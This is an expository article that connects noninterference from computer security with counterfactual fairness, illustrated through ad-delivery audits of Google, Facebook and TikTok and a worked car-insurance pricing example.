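# Counterfactual fairness and path-specific effects as causal counterparts of noninterference

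## Noninterference and causal models

Noninterference is a definition of confidentiality from computer security. A system satisfies it if changing the secret inputs while holding the public inputs fixed never changes the public outputs. Since about 2017, machine learning researchers have proposed similar requirements for decisions about people, such as those in lending and insurance pricing. Counterfactual fairness, for example, requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if a protected attribute, such as their race or sex, had been different.

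The resemblance is limited because a programmer can rerun a program with a different secret to see what it would have printed, but nobody can rerun a person's life with a different sex. The fairness definitions therefore rely on a causal model, a set of equations that describes how the facts about that person came about. The guarantee can be no better than these equations, and people often disagree about them.

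### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* for a machine with several users, who issue commands that change its state and see outputs that depend on that state. One group of users does not interfere with another if, for every sequence of commands, the second group sees exactly what it would have seen with the first group's commands deleted. The same test works for a set of commands. For example, if the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F do not interfere with a certain user, nobody can use them to change what that user reads from F. If F did not exist at the start, the machine will keep reporting to that user that it does not exist, even after somebody has created it.

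Most later work states the idea for programs. Let P be a program that takes a secret input h and a public input l (for "high" and "low" confidentiality) and produces a public output P(h, l). The program is noninterfering if

P(h1, l) = P(h2, l) for all h1, h2 and l.

In their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain that noninterference is usually proved by showing that an attacker cannot tell apart two runs that differ only in their secret input. In his Harvard lecture course *Language-Based Security*, Chong traces essentially this definition to Cohen's 1976 work on "strong dependency", six years before Goguen and Meseguer's paper.

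Noninterference allows a program that outputs l + 4. It also allows one that outputs h − h, which reads the secret h but always outputs zero. It rules out a program that outputs h, and also one that sets its output to 0 and then changes it to 1 only if h is odd. This last program never copies h, and when h is even it does not touch the output after the first step, so a monitor watching only that run would see nothing suspicious. Yet an outsider who sees the final 0 can infer that h is even. Noninterference is therefore a property of sets of runs, and finding the violation requires comparing the run that happened with one that did not.

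A proof of noninterference is about a model of the system and its observer, so it covers only the outputs that the model lists as visible. Chong gives the example of a program that loops forever if the secret h is greater than zero. The standard definition accepts this program because it compares only runs that finish, but an outsider who notices that the program has hung learns that h is positive. Running time and power consumption can also leak secrets. Sabelfeld and Myers single out power consumption as a worry for smart cards, which draw their power from a terminal that may belong to the attacker. Stronger versions of noninterference add termination or timing to the visible outputs. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the noninterference specifications of a range of formally verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways that make it harder to work out what each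 proof implies.

For programs that make random choices, noninterference must also account for the probabilities of outputs. A program might output a secret four-digit PIN with some probability and otherwise output a random four-digit number. Every number can come out whatever the PIN is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on the PIN. But the true PIN comes up more often than any other number, so an attacker who can run the program many times will find it. Probabilistic noninterference rules out this leak by requiring that the distribution of public outputs not depend on the secret input.

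### Permitted releases

Strict noninterference is often impossible to achieve, and the standard example is a password checker. Given a secret stored password h and a public guess l, the checker outputs "yes" if h = l and "no" otherwise. For the guess 4071, it outputs "yes" if the stored password is 4071 and "no" if it is 9310. The output depends on the secret even when the public input is fixed, so the checker interferes. A noninterfering checker would have to answer each guess without regard to the stored password, so it could not check passwords.

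Sabelfeld and Myers point out in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* that an attacker whose login fails learns that the password is not the one just tried. For a four-digit PIN, that leaves 9,999 of 10,000 candidates, which hardly matters as long as the attacker gets only a few attempts. A program that prints the PIN on the screen reveals it completely, but noninterference rejects both this program and the login check, and provides no way to rank them.

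Security researchers relax noninterference by allowing declassification, a permitted and specified release of secret information. For example, a shop may print the last four digits of a card number on a receipt, and an auctioneer may publish sealed bids once the auction has closed. Sabelfeld and Myers define precisely what such a permission allows with a small change to noninterference, which they call delimited release. Let e(h, l) be the quantity that the designer has agreed to release. The program must then satisfy P(h1, l) = P(h2, l) for every l and for every pair h1, h2 with e(h1, l) = e(h2, l), so that an outside observer cannot distinguish two secrets that agree on the released quantity.

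For the password checker, e is whether h equals l, and the checker satisfies the condition. If e is a constant, the condition reduces to plain noninterference. If e is h itself, the condition compares each secret only with itself and forbids nothing.

Delimited release also catches programs that abuse a legitimate release. Suppose a company agrees to publish the average of its employees' salaries. A program that computes and prints the average gives the same output if two employees swap salaries. Another program could overwrite every salary with the first employee's before averaging them, which reveals that employee's salary. If two employees earn 2 and 3, this program prints 2, and if they swap salaries, it prints 3. Delimited release rejects it because the output changes even though the true average is 2.5 in both cases.

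Delimited release does not check whether e is acceptable to release, so somebody has to judge that beforehand. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, classify release policies by what information they release, who releases it, where in the system, and when, and they show how a policy that settles only one of these can fail on another. For example, a rule that lets a shop see at most four digits of a card number at each purchase doesn't specify who picks the digits, so an attacker who asks for different digits at different purchases can collect the whole number. They also note that if e is an encrypted or scrambled version of the secret, and no two secrets have the same scrambled version, delimited release would accept a program that prints the secret outright, because any two secrets that agree on e are the same secret.

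### Structural causal models

In all of these examples, the function P is given by a program that someone wrote. For questions about people and their circumstances, a structural causal model supplies the function. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining such a model as three sets. U contains background variables, the factors the model does not explain. V contains the observable variables. F contains one equation for each observable variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and some of the background variables. Once the background variables have values, the equations determine all the observable variables, so the model can represent an individual by the values of the background variables.

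Every such model has a graph, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A directed path follows the arrows forwards, and the descendants of A are the variables that can be reached from A along directed paths. Kusner and colleagues assume that the graph has no cycles, so no variable is its own descendant.

Here is a very small model. Let A be an attribute with the value 0 or 1, let X be a score, and let U stand for everything else that affects the score. The score follows the equation

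X = U + 2A,

and A takes its value from a background factor of its own, unrelated to U. A decision rule accepts anyone whose score is 4 or more. The graph has arrows from A and from U to the score X, and an arrow from X to the decision. The one directed path from the attribute to the decision therefore runs through the score.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Formally, do(A = 0) replaces the equation for A with A = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. A randomised experiment does this physically, since the experimenter sets the treatment regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. Setting a variable differs from observing it. Suppose U can be any whole number from 0 to 5. If we observe a score of 7, we can conclude that A = 1, because nobody with A = 0 scores above 5, but if we set the score to 7, we learn nothing about A.

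A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same individual if another variable had been different. Computing one takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction: infer the background variables from the evidence. Since 5 = U + 2, this person has U = 3.
2. Action: intervene. Replace the equation for A with A = 0.
3. Prediction: recompute with the inferred background and the altered equations. X = 3 + 0 = 3.

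The person's actual score was 5, and the rule accepted them. Had A been 0, their score would have been 3 and the rule would have rejected them. Kusner and colleagues write the counterfactual score as X_{A←0}(u), the value X takes when the background is u and A is set to 0.

Usually the evidence does not determine U exactly, and abduction then yields a probability distribution over U. Suppose U is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5, and we know only that a person has A = 1 and succeeded. Success with A = 1 requires U + 2 ≥ 4, so U must be 2, 3, 4 or 5, each with probability 1/4. Had A been 0, only the values 4 and 5 would have sufficed, so the probability that this person would still have succeeded is 1/2. Under a plain intervention that sets A to 0 for someone picked at random from the population, the probability of success is 2/6, or 1/3. The counterfactual probability is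 higher because it takes into account this person's actual success, which is evidence of a high U.

This calculation depends on the assumed equation. If the true relation were X = U + A, the person with A = 1 and X = 5 would have U = 4, the counterfactual score would be 4, and the person would still be accepted. The single observation fits either equation equally well. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the equations is a strong assumption, but it makes computing counterfactuals possible.

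### Influence and correlation

One variable influences another if intervening on the first can change the second. Two variables are correlated if knowing one helps to predict the other. Influence and correlation often occur together, but either can occur without the other, and much confusion about security and fairness comes from conflating them.

A program's output can be correlated with a secret input that has no influence on it. Suppose a program receives a customer's postcode as public input and the customer's income as secret input, and prints the postcode. The program is noninterfering because no change to the income changes the output, but anyone who knows the city can still make a decent guess at the income. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude from their approach breaches in which somebody infers unauthorised information from authorised information, whether by logic or by statistics.

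Other security researchers tried to forbid inference itself with a definition called nondeducibility, which requires that what an outsider sees not rule out any possible value of the secret. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, objected that this is a theory of information sharing, not information flow. For example, nondeducibility is symmetric, so forbidding information to pass from secret to public also forbids it to pass from public to secret, which is harmless and which most systems need. Correlation is also symmetric, but influence has a direction. In the model above, changing A changes the score, but changing the score by hand does not change A.

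A variable can influence another without being correlated with it. Let U be a fair coin that lands 0 or 1, and let X equal U when A = 0 and 1 − U when A = 1. X is 0 half the time and 1 half the time whatever A is, so A does not help predict X. Yet changing A would flip X for every individual. In a second model, X equals U and A has no effect. A randomised experiment on A would give the same results in both models, even though A affects every individual in the first and none in the second.

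Counterfactual fairness and related definitions restrict influence but do not forbid correlation itself. A decision that depends only on variables that A cannot affect may still favour people with A = 1 on average if those variables are correlated with A for some other reason.

Noninterference also restricts influence, and Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that interference is a causal effect in Pearl's sense. A program can still pass the security test and fail a causal one. We can treat the decision rule from the example, "accept if X is 4 or more", as a program with A as its secret input and X as its public input. The rule doesn't use A, so changing A while holding X fixed leaves the decision unchanged, and the rule is noninterfering. But the three-step calculation showed that the person with a score of 5 would have been rejected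 had A been 0. The results differ because the security test holds the score fixed, while in the causal model the score responds to A. If we drew the system's boundary wider, so that it took A and U as inputs and computed the score itself, it would fail the security test too.

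## Ads shown to test browsers: interference as a causal effect

An outsider who wants to know whether Google uses the sites people visit to choose the ads they later see cannot read the program, which runs on Google's servers. She also cannot rerun it with only the browsing history changed, because its inputs include the behaviour of other users and the bids of advertisers. Tschantz and colleagues proved, in a 2014 technical report that became a 2015 conference paper, that such an outsider can never detect a flow of information with certainty. But because interference is a causal effect, she can look for it with a randomised experiment, as a scientist would test a drug.

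Several researchers were already probing Google's ads by then, mostly without a formal account of what their comparisons proved. Sweeney had searched for first names and found that characteristically black names brought up more ads containing the word "arrested" than characteristically white names did. Researchers have since used the same design to test language models that screen résumés. Guha and colleagues had compared the ads shown to three browsers, two of which behaved identically, to see how much ads vary by chance. Tschantz and colleagues treated these experiments as information flow analysis. Like a mapmaker who draws a street that doesn't exist to catch anyone who copies the map, the experimenter controls one input to a system she cannot inspect and looks for its trace in the output.

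### Why no outside test is certain

The outsider can choose some inputs, such as the sites a browser visits, and see some outputs, such as the ads on a news page. She cannot read the program, see its internal state or reset it. A software tester, by contrast, can run a program twice from the same starting state with different secrets. Google's system keeps a record of earlier visits and the supply of ads changes over time, so by the time an outsider tries a second sequence of inputs, the system has already changed.

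Tschantz and colleagues prove that under these conditions any method that ever reports interference will report it falsely for some system. Suppose an analyst feeds a system a sequence of inputs, sees a sequence of outputs and concludes that information has flowed. Another system could produce the same outputs in the same order whatever its inputs. That system is noninterfering, but the analyst would wrongly reach the same conclusion about it, even if she could see every input and output. For example, someone might visit ten car sites and then see an ad for a car dealer, but she would have seen the same ad from a server that was going to show it to everyone at that moment.

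Likewise, if there are at least two possible secret inputs and two possible public outputs, any method that ever certifies a system as noninterfering will also certify some system that interferes. This is because one can always construct a system that matches everything the analyst saw but would have behaved differently had the first secret input been different.

### The equivalence

To connect interference with causation, Tschantz and colleagues use a definition of effect close to Pearl's. X has an effect on Y, with Z held at z, if there are two values x1 and x2 such that

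P(Y | do(X = x1), do(Z = z)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x2), do(Z = z)).

Let H be the secret channels of a system and L the public ones. The theorem states that the system has interference from H to L if and only if, with the public inputs held fixed at some sequence, the secret inputs affect the public outputs.

The proof turns the system into a structural causal model. The model has equations for the machine's next state, which depends on its current state and inputs and possibly some randomness, and for its outputs, which depend on its state. It also has equations for the inputs, which users choose in response to background factors and the outputs they have already seen.

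Now intervene on all the inputs. This removes the equations for the users' choices and leaves those for the machine untouched. The probability of any sequence of public outputs then comes only from the machine's own rules, so

P(outputs = o | do(inputs = i)) = the probability that the machine produces o when fed i.

Probabilistic noninterference compares the right-hand side for two input sequences that differ only in their secret part, and the definition of effect compares the left-hand side for the same two sequences. The two sides are equal, so there is interference exactly when there is an effect.

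The theorem is fairly easy to prove because the causal model is the machine rewritten as equations. For the same reason, nobody needs to argue about the model here. Whatever program Google runs determines the correct equations, and the experimenter does not need to know them as long as she can carry out the intervention.

However, she must hold the public inputs fixed, and for Google these include advertisers' bids, which she cannot see. Tschantz and colleagues therefore widen the system's boundary, as one could with the decision rule and the score. They study Google and its advertisers as a single system, in which bids are internal messages. An effect then no longer implies interference within Google's own program. For example, Google might pass a visitor's interests to an advertiser, who then bids more for that visitor. The visitor would see a different ad even if Google's program always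 chose the same ad for the same bids.

### From coin flips to p-values

Tschantz and colleagues explain the experimental design with the example of a drug that might kill mice. Each mouse belongs to one of four types: it will die within the week regardless, survive regardless, die only if treated, or survive only if treated. A scientist can never see the same mouse both treated and untreated, but she can split a large number of mice at random. Suppose every treated mouse then dies and every untreated one lives. If the drug had no effect, chance must have put all the mice that were going to die anyway in the treated group, which is very unlikely. So the drug probably killed at least one of them.

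The experimental units in the web experiments are fresh browser instances, each with its own cookies and history. The experimenter randomly assigns five of ten browsers to visit car sites while the other five stay idle, and then has all ten collect ads from the same page at the same time.

A permutation test expresses the result as a probability. The experimenter picks a statistic, such as the number of car ads shown to the five browsers that visited car sites minus the number shown to the idle five. She computes it for each of the 252 ways to divide the ten browsers into two groups of five, including the actual one. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a value at least as large as the actual division does. If browsing has no effect on the ads, the group labels are arbitrary and every division was equally likely to have been the real one. If the actual division alone gives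 the largest value, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

This is consistent with the impossibility result. A server that shows a fixed list of ads can still imitate a flow, but only if the experimenter's random assignment happens to match the list. The experimenter therefore can't be certain that a flow exists, but does know the rate of false alarms.

The permutation test also doesn't require the browsers to be independent of one another, which matters because they aren't. In four trials, browsers that ran alone collected 37, 46, 58 and 57 different ads, while browsers that ran alongside seven others collected 25, 33, 47 and 52.

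Tschantz and colleagues tested the method on a flow they expected to find. In each of 20 runs, five browsers visited sites that Google returned for searches such as "BMW buy" and "local car dealers", while five idled. Each browser then tried to collect 50 text ads from the *Times of India* website. The runs produced 9,832 ads, 281 of them unique. Tschantz and colleagues analysed the ads with three permutation tests and the standard χ² test, which assumes independent observations. They then repeated the experiment with all ten browsers idle, so there was no flow to detect.

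| Test | Runs with p < 0.05, car sites vs idle | Runs with p < 0.05, idle vs idle |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test on the similarity of the two groups' ads | 18 of 20 | 1 |
| Permutation test on the number of ads with car-related keywords | 18 of 20 | 1 |
| Permutation test on the share of browsers that saw any such ad | 0 of 20 | 1 |
| χ² test on ads with car-related keywords | 20 of 20 | 12 |

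A 5% threshold should produce one false alarm in 20. The χ² test gave a significant result in 12 runs where the two groups had done the same thing, although it looks best if we count only the runs with a real difference.

The test on the share of browsers that saw any car ad failed in the other direction. It did not detect the flow in any of 20 runs, while a test on the count of keywords in the same ads detected it in 18. With only five browsers in a group, the share can take few values, so it is too coarse to tell the groups apart. A permutation test on three browsers, as in the study by Guha and colleagues, is similarly limited because it cannot give a p-value below 1/6.

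### Gender in Google's ad settings

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) applied the method on a larger scale. Google's Ad Settings page let users see and edit some of what Google had inferred about them, including their gender and interests. The paper's tool, AdFisher, creates simulated users, has them visit sites or change settings, and collects the ads they receive. The 21 experiments used 17,370 simulated users and collected more than 600,000 ads.

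In the best-known of these experiments, in May 2014, half of the browsers set their gender to female and half to male. All then visited the 100 top-ranked employment websites and collected ads from the *Times of India*. The hardware could run only ten browsers at once, so Datta and colleagues ran 100 blocks of ten. They compared browsers only within the same block, to keep changes in the ads over time from being mistaken for an effect of gender.

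They also avoided guessing which ads might differ by training a classifier on the ads from 900 of the browsers to predict whether a browser's gender was set to female or male. When tested on the other 100 browsers, it was right 93% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. The p-value was below 0.00005, even after correcting for the five gender experiments they ran.

The two ads that most strongly indicated a male browser came from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The more common of the two reached 402 male browsers and 60 female ones.

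The other four gender experiments found no significant difference. One, also in May, skipped the employment sites, and the classifier did no better than chance. The other three ran in July with the employment sites included, and the classifier's accuracy was between 55% and 57%. In the July experiment that repeated the original set-up, the coaching ads appeared 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male browsers, but that was too few for a significant result. The May finding is therefore strong evidence that the gender setting affected ads on one site in one month, but it depends largely on two ads from a single company.

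Another finding replicated better. Browsers that had visited sites about substance abuse received ads for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, and the idle browsers received none. The difference was significant in all three repeats, including one on the *Guardian* website. The Ad Settings page showed no trace of the visits. Datta and colleagues suspected remarketing, in which companies advertise to people who have already visited their website, because the browsers had visited the centre's own site.

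Neither the gender result nor the rehabilitation result shows who was responsible. The coaching company might have asked Google to favour men, or Google's software might have learned that men were more likely to click. As outsiders, Datta and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and they noted that Google's policies allowed it to serve different ads by gender. They called the outcome discrimination and considered it unjust, but acknowledged that no experiment can establish injustice.

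The July results also don't show that Google had stopped using the gender setting. An experiment can reveal an effect, but it may also miss one because the sample was too small, the statistic too insensitive or the website badly chosen. Tschantz and colleagues had found no effects on the Fox News website before they moved to the *Times of India*. They write that establishing noninterference by experiment would require trying every statistic on every sequence of inputs, which is impossible. The alternative is to prove noninterference within a theory of how the system works, but the guarantee would then depend on whether the theory is correct.

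### Later audits of ad delivery

Later researchers placed ads themselves, which made it easier to tell whether the advertiser or the platform had caused a skew. If they chose a broad audience, any skew in who saw the ad did not come from an advertiser who targeted men. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues used this approach on Facebook and found that ad delivery could be skewed even when targeting was highly inclusive. The advertiser's budget and the ad's content both contributed to the skew, which came partly from competition between advertisers and partly from Facebook's predictions of which users would find an ad relevant.

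*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) describes a method that controls for differences in qualifications between men and women, which a platform might cite to explain a skew. It found a gender skew on Facebook beyond what qualifications could justify and no such skew on LinkedIn. As with the July 2014 results, failing to detect a skew on LinkedIn does not prove that there is none.

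In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, reached a settlement with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads. Under the settlement, Meta compares each group's share of an ad's impressions with that group's share of eligible users, weighted by how many ads they usually see. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience and the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the "variance" is 10%. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance by gender must be at most 10% for 91.7% of ads. Meta meets such targets by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids for particular users, so the remedy itself treats users differently. The settlement limits the correlation between group and delivery but does not require that a user's gender or race have no influence on delivery, so a system could comply while violating noninterference.

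Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's system by running pairs of identical ads with and without it. The system reduced variance, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. They point out that the settlement counts impressions, so a platform can improve its figures by showing an ad repeatedly to the same people. Their alternative, which splits an advertiser's budget between groups, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. *Into the Unknown* (2026) adds that Meta's system covers only Meta's own platforms, whereas an advertiser can split a budget without waiting for a platform to act.

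Other researchers still use simulated users. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) created three pairs of TikTok accounts. The accounts in each pair had the same interests, but one posed as a minor and the other as an adult. The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show minors ads based on profiling, but it counts a video as an ad only if the platform was paid to promote it. The accounts received 7,095 videos over ten days. The formal ads shown to the minors showed no sign of profiling. Promotional videos outside the legal definition, such as those that brands pay influencers to make, matched the minors' interests closely, and most closely where the creators had not disclosed that the content was commercial. If the browser or account is the unit, as Tschantz and colleagues recommend, this is a sample of only six. Still, the result illustrates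 how much the choice of outputs matters, since TikTok appears to pass a noninterference test on formal ads and to fail it once we count all commercial videos.

### The setting and the person

Datta and colleagues could not change anyone's gender, so they changed a field on a settings page that they describe as a surrogate for it. A woman's gender may affect which sites she visits, what she buys and what she searches for, and any of these may affect her ads. The browsers in both groups visited the same sites, so these differences played no part. The experiment could therefore have found no effect of the setting even if real men and women received very different ads.

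An experimenter could instead try to simulate gender through browsing. Tschantz and colleagues had one browser repeatedly visit the 100 top-ranked sites for women and another the 100 top-ranked sites for men, and Google took about 30 hours to infer a gender for either. But those sites differ in many ways besides their visitors' gender, so if the ads had differed, gender might not have been the reason. The theorem does not help here, because it concerns a system's inputs, and a person's gender is not one of them.

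The same distinction arises for differential privacy, a weaker counterpart of noninterference for databases. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record never multiplies the probability of any output by more than e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε = 0.1. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2018) shows that this limits the causal effect of a record, whereas noninterference would require no effect. In its example, Ada's genetic condition affects both her own record and that of her son Byron. Intervening on Ada's record alone leaves Byron's unchanged, so the limit of e^ε applies. If we could change whether Ada has the condition, Byron's record might change too, and the limit would rise to e^(2ε).

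## Car insurance premiums: counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness involves changing the person's gender rather than just an input setting. It uses a causal model to work out what else about the person, such as their job, salary or car, would have been different. Car insurance is a convenient first case because its causal model is small enough to work through by hand.

### What the definition requires

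Let A be a person's protected attribute, X everything else on record about them, U the background variables and Ŷ the prediction or decision. Kusner and colleagues call Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every x and a that can occur together,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every value a′ that A could take.

Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the decision after setting A to a′ and recomputing everything downstream of it, including X. The conditions after the vertical bar are the evidence from which the abduction step infers U. The left-hand side sets A to the value it already has, so it describes the decision this person actually gets. The right-hand side describes the decision the same person would have got if A had been a′.

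Both sides condition on A = a, the person's actual attribute, even though the right-hand side is about a world in which A is a′. This is because x is a record of someone whose attribute is a, and we can only infer that person's background correctly if we use both facts. In the earlier example with X = U + 2A, a person with A = 1 and a score of 5 has U = 3, while a person with A = 0 and a score of 5 has U = 5. If the right-hand side conditioned on A = 0, the definition would compare these two people with each other. A rule that ranked people by U alone would then look discriminatory, even though changing anyone's attribute would not change their ranking. Silva (2024), one of Kusner's co-authors, makes the same point in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, arguing that it makes no sense to treat this comparison as a causal effect because one person would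 not in general have the same X under both values of A.

A definition could avoid counterfactuals by requiring only that P(Ŷ | do(A = a)) be the same for every a. Kusner and colleagues reject this because it constrains only the average effect, so strong discrimination against half the population could be cancelled out by strong favouritism toward the other half.

Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to have the same probability distribution in the actual and counterfactual worlds, as in probabilistic noninterference, but the decision itself can differ. An insurer that awarded discounts by tossing a coin would satisfy the definition, even though the coin might land differently in the counterfactual world. The coin toss would not predict a driver's risk, but counterfactual fairness does not require accurate predictions.

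### Predictors that use only what the attribute cannot affect

The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the protected attribute A cannot change. Kusner and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on non-descendants of A.

To prove it, let W be a variable that is neither A nor a descendant of A. For any given u, the value of W depends only on its own equation and those of its ancestors. An intervention on A changes only the equation for A, which is not an ancestor of W, so W has the same value whatever we set A to. The same holds for any function of such variables. Both sides of the definition therefore average the same prediction over the same distribution of U, so they are equal.

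The lemma also covers background variables, because nothing in the model causes them. This matters because a person's race or sex may affect almost everything an insurer has on file. Kusner and colleagues therefore propose using the causal model to infer each person's U from x and a, then training the predictor on U and any recorded non-descendants.

Surprisingly, the lemma also permits a rule that rejects applicants because of their mother's race. A mother's race is a cause of her child's race, not an effect of it, so the rule would be counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's own race. Kusner and colleagues reply that the problem is the choice of protected attributes, and that anyone who protects race should also protect the mother's race. Some readers took this to mean that the definition automatically protects every cause of a protected attribute. Silva has since clarified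 that it does not, and taken the blame for a confusing paragraph. Someone has to choose which attributes to protect, just as someone has to choose which of a program's inputs are secret.

### The insurer's two rules

In the standard example, from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of a certain race prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it overcharges members of that race.

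Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the colour of the car with its engine power and race with gender, which they code as 0 or 1. Their causal model is

engine = 3 · gender + 8 · aggressiveness,
accident = 20 · aggressiveness,

where aggressiveness is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to gender. They don't claim that gender really affects engine power in this way. The insurer adds a surcharge if it predicts an accident figure above 12, which corresponds to an aggressiveness above 0.6. It can't observe aggressiveness, but it does know the customer's engine power and gender.

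Teuber and Beckert fitted two linear rules to data generated from this model. One uses engine power alone and adds the surcharge if

188 · engine ≥ 1049,

that is, if engine power is at least 5.58. For a driver of gender 0, engine power is 8 times aggressiveness, so the surcharge applies from an aggressiveness of 0.697. For a driver of gender 1, the extra 3 units of engine power lower that cut-off to 0.322. If we measure aggressiveness in whole steps from 0 to 100, the cut-offs are 70 and 33.

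Every driver between 33 and 69 would therefore get a different decision if their gender were different. This range covers 37 of the 101 possible values, or 0.366, which matches the 0.36 that Teuber and Beckert report as the "fairness spread". The rule surcharges 67% of drivers of gender 1 and 31% of drivers of gender 0, although the two groups have the same number of accidents.

The other rule uses both variables and adds the surcharge if

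248 · engine − 749 · gender ≥ 1121.

Substituting the equation for engine power turns the left-hand side into 1984 · aggressiveness − 5 · gender. The engine power that comes from gender adds 744 and the gender term subtracts 749, so the two nearly cancel. The cut-offs are 0.565 for gender 0 and 0.568 for gender 1. In whole steps both are 57, so no driver's surcharge depends on their gender. Teuber and Beckert find that this rule is counterfactually fair, although on a continuous scale about 0.25% of drivers would still be treated differently.

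A driver of gender 1 with an aggressiveness of 50 has an engine power of 7, so the engine-only rule adds the surcharge. With gender 0, the same driver would have had an engine power of 4 and paid no surcharge. Under the rule that uses gender, the driver's total is 987 with gender 1 and 992 with gender 0, and both fall short of 1121.

The cancellation is not a coincidence. Suppose that X = αA + βU and the outcome is Y = γU, with A and U unrelated. Kusner and colleagues prove that the least-squares prediction of Y from X and A is

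(γ/β) · X − (αγ/β) · A,

which simplifies to γU. With the insurer's numbers, this is 2.5 · engine − 7.5 · gender, or exactly 20 · aggressiveness. Teuber and Beckert's fitted coefficients are close to these. Ordinary regression finds the fair rule unprompted because engine power is a distorted measure of aggressiveness and the gender field is what lets the regression remove the distortion. If we leave gender out, the distortion stays in the premium.

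Noninterference and counterfactual fairness therefore give opposite verdicts on these rules:

| Rule | Change the gender field, keep engine power fixed | Change the driver's gender, let engine power respond |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power only | Decision never changes | Decision changes for about 37% of drivers |
| Engine power and gender | Decision can change | Decision never changes, in whole steps |

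If an auditor flipped the gender field but kept engine power at 7, the total under the fair rule would rise from 987 to 1736 and include the surcharge. But a driver of gender 0 with an engine power of 7 has an aggressiveness of about 88, so the auditor would be comparing the original driver with a much more dangerous one. "Fairness through unawareness", which hides the attribute from the decision maker, would ban the fair rule and allow the unfair one.

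### When the attribute really affects the outcome

Regression yields the fair rule only because gender has no effect on accidents in this model. If gender added 5 to the accident figure, a regression on engine power and gender would predict 20 · aggressiveness + 5 · gender, so the surcharge would depend on gender. To satisfy counterfactual fairness, the insurer would have to drop the gender term and accept worse predictions.

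*Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (Beigang, 2020) argues that counterfactual fairness is sometimes the wrong requirement. In its example, a transport department measures people's driving ability to predict their accident rates and decide who gets a licence. A severe visual impairment is a disability, hence a protected attribute, and it lowers driving ability. Counterfactual fairness therefore forbids the prediction, although hardly anyone would call it unfair. Beigang proposes requiring only that a protected attribute's effect on the prediction not exceed its effect on the outcome. When the attribute has no effect on the outcome, as in the insurer's model, this condition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

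I think Beigang is right about the licence, but his condition gives up a lot of protection. Kusner and colleagues describe a world in which prejudiced employers turn away qualified members of one group, who then default on loans more often because they are out of work. Group membership causes defaults in that world, so Beigang's condition would let the bank pass the employers' prejudice on to its customers, which counterfactual fairness forbids. Yet the risk of default is real, and Silva concedes that a loan may not help such an applicant. He answers that governments, charities or tax incentives for banks could spread the cost of failure. A definition that restricts only some of the routes from the attribute to the decision would separate the licence case from the loan case, since eyesight and prejudice act through different routes.

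### Joining the rule to the causal model

The conflict between noninterference and counterfactual fairness disappears if we include the causal model in the program, as with the earlier decision rule and score. Let Q be a program that takes a gender g as its secret input and the driver's background u as its public input, computes engine power from the causal model, and then runs the insurer's rule P. Holding the public input fixed now means holding the driver fixed. Lemma 4 of Teuber and Beckert states that if P has two possible outcomes, it is counterfactually fair if and only if Q satisfies noninterference.

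If Q involves no randomness and satisfies noninterference, its decision for each u is the same under every gender, so the two sides of the fairness definition are equal whatever the evidence implies about u.

Conversely, suppose the rule is counterfactually fair, and consider a driver with gender g, background u and record x. The rule uses only g and x, so they determine the actual decision. The left-hand side of the definition therefore gives that decision probability 1, and so must the right-hand side. Hence everyone with gender g and record x, including this driver, would have received the same decision with the other gender. Since this holds for every driver who can occur, Q is noninterfering.

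Tschantz and colleagues could leave the equations of their causal model unspecified, but this example requires specifying the part of Q that computes engine power from gender. If that part is wrong, the proof doesn't apply to real drivers.

Teuber and Beckert also measure how far a program is from noninterference. Let μ(g, l) be the probability that a program gives the favourable outcome for group g and public input l. The fairness spread is

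S = Σ_l P(l) · max over g1, g2 of [μ(g1, l) − μ(g2, l)].

For each public input, we take the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups, then average these gaps to get S. If the program is deterministic, each gap is 0 or 1, so S is the share of public inputs for which changing the group could change the decision. With only two groups, S computed for the joined program Q is exactly the probability that a random individual would have been treated differently in the other group.

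The measure comes from security research on how much a program leaks, which often uses the probability that an attacker who sees the public input and the output guesses the secret in one try. If a password has three equally likely values and the attacker tests one of them with the program, the probability of then guessing the password is 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3.

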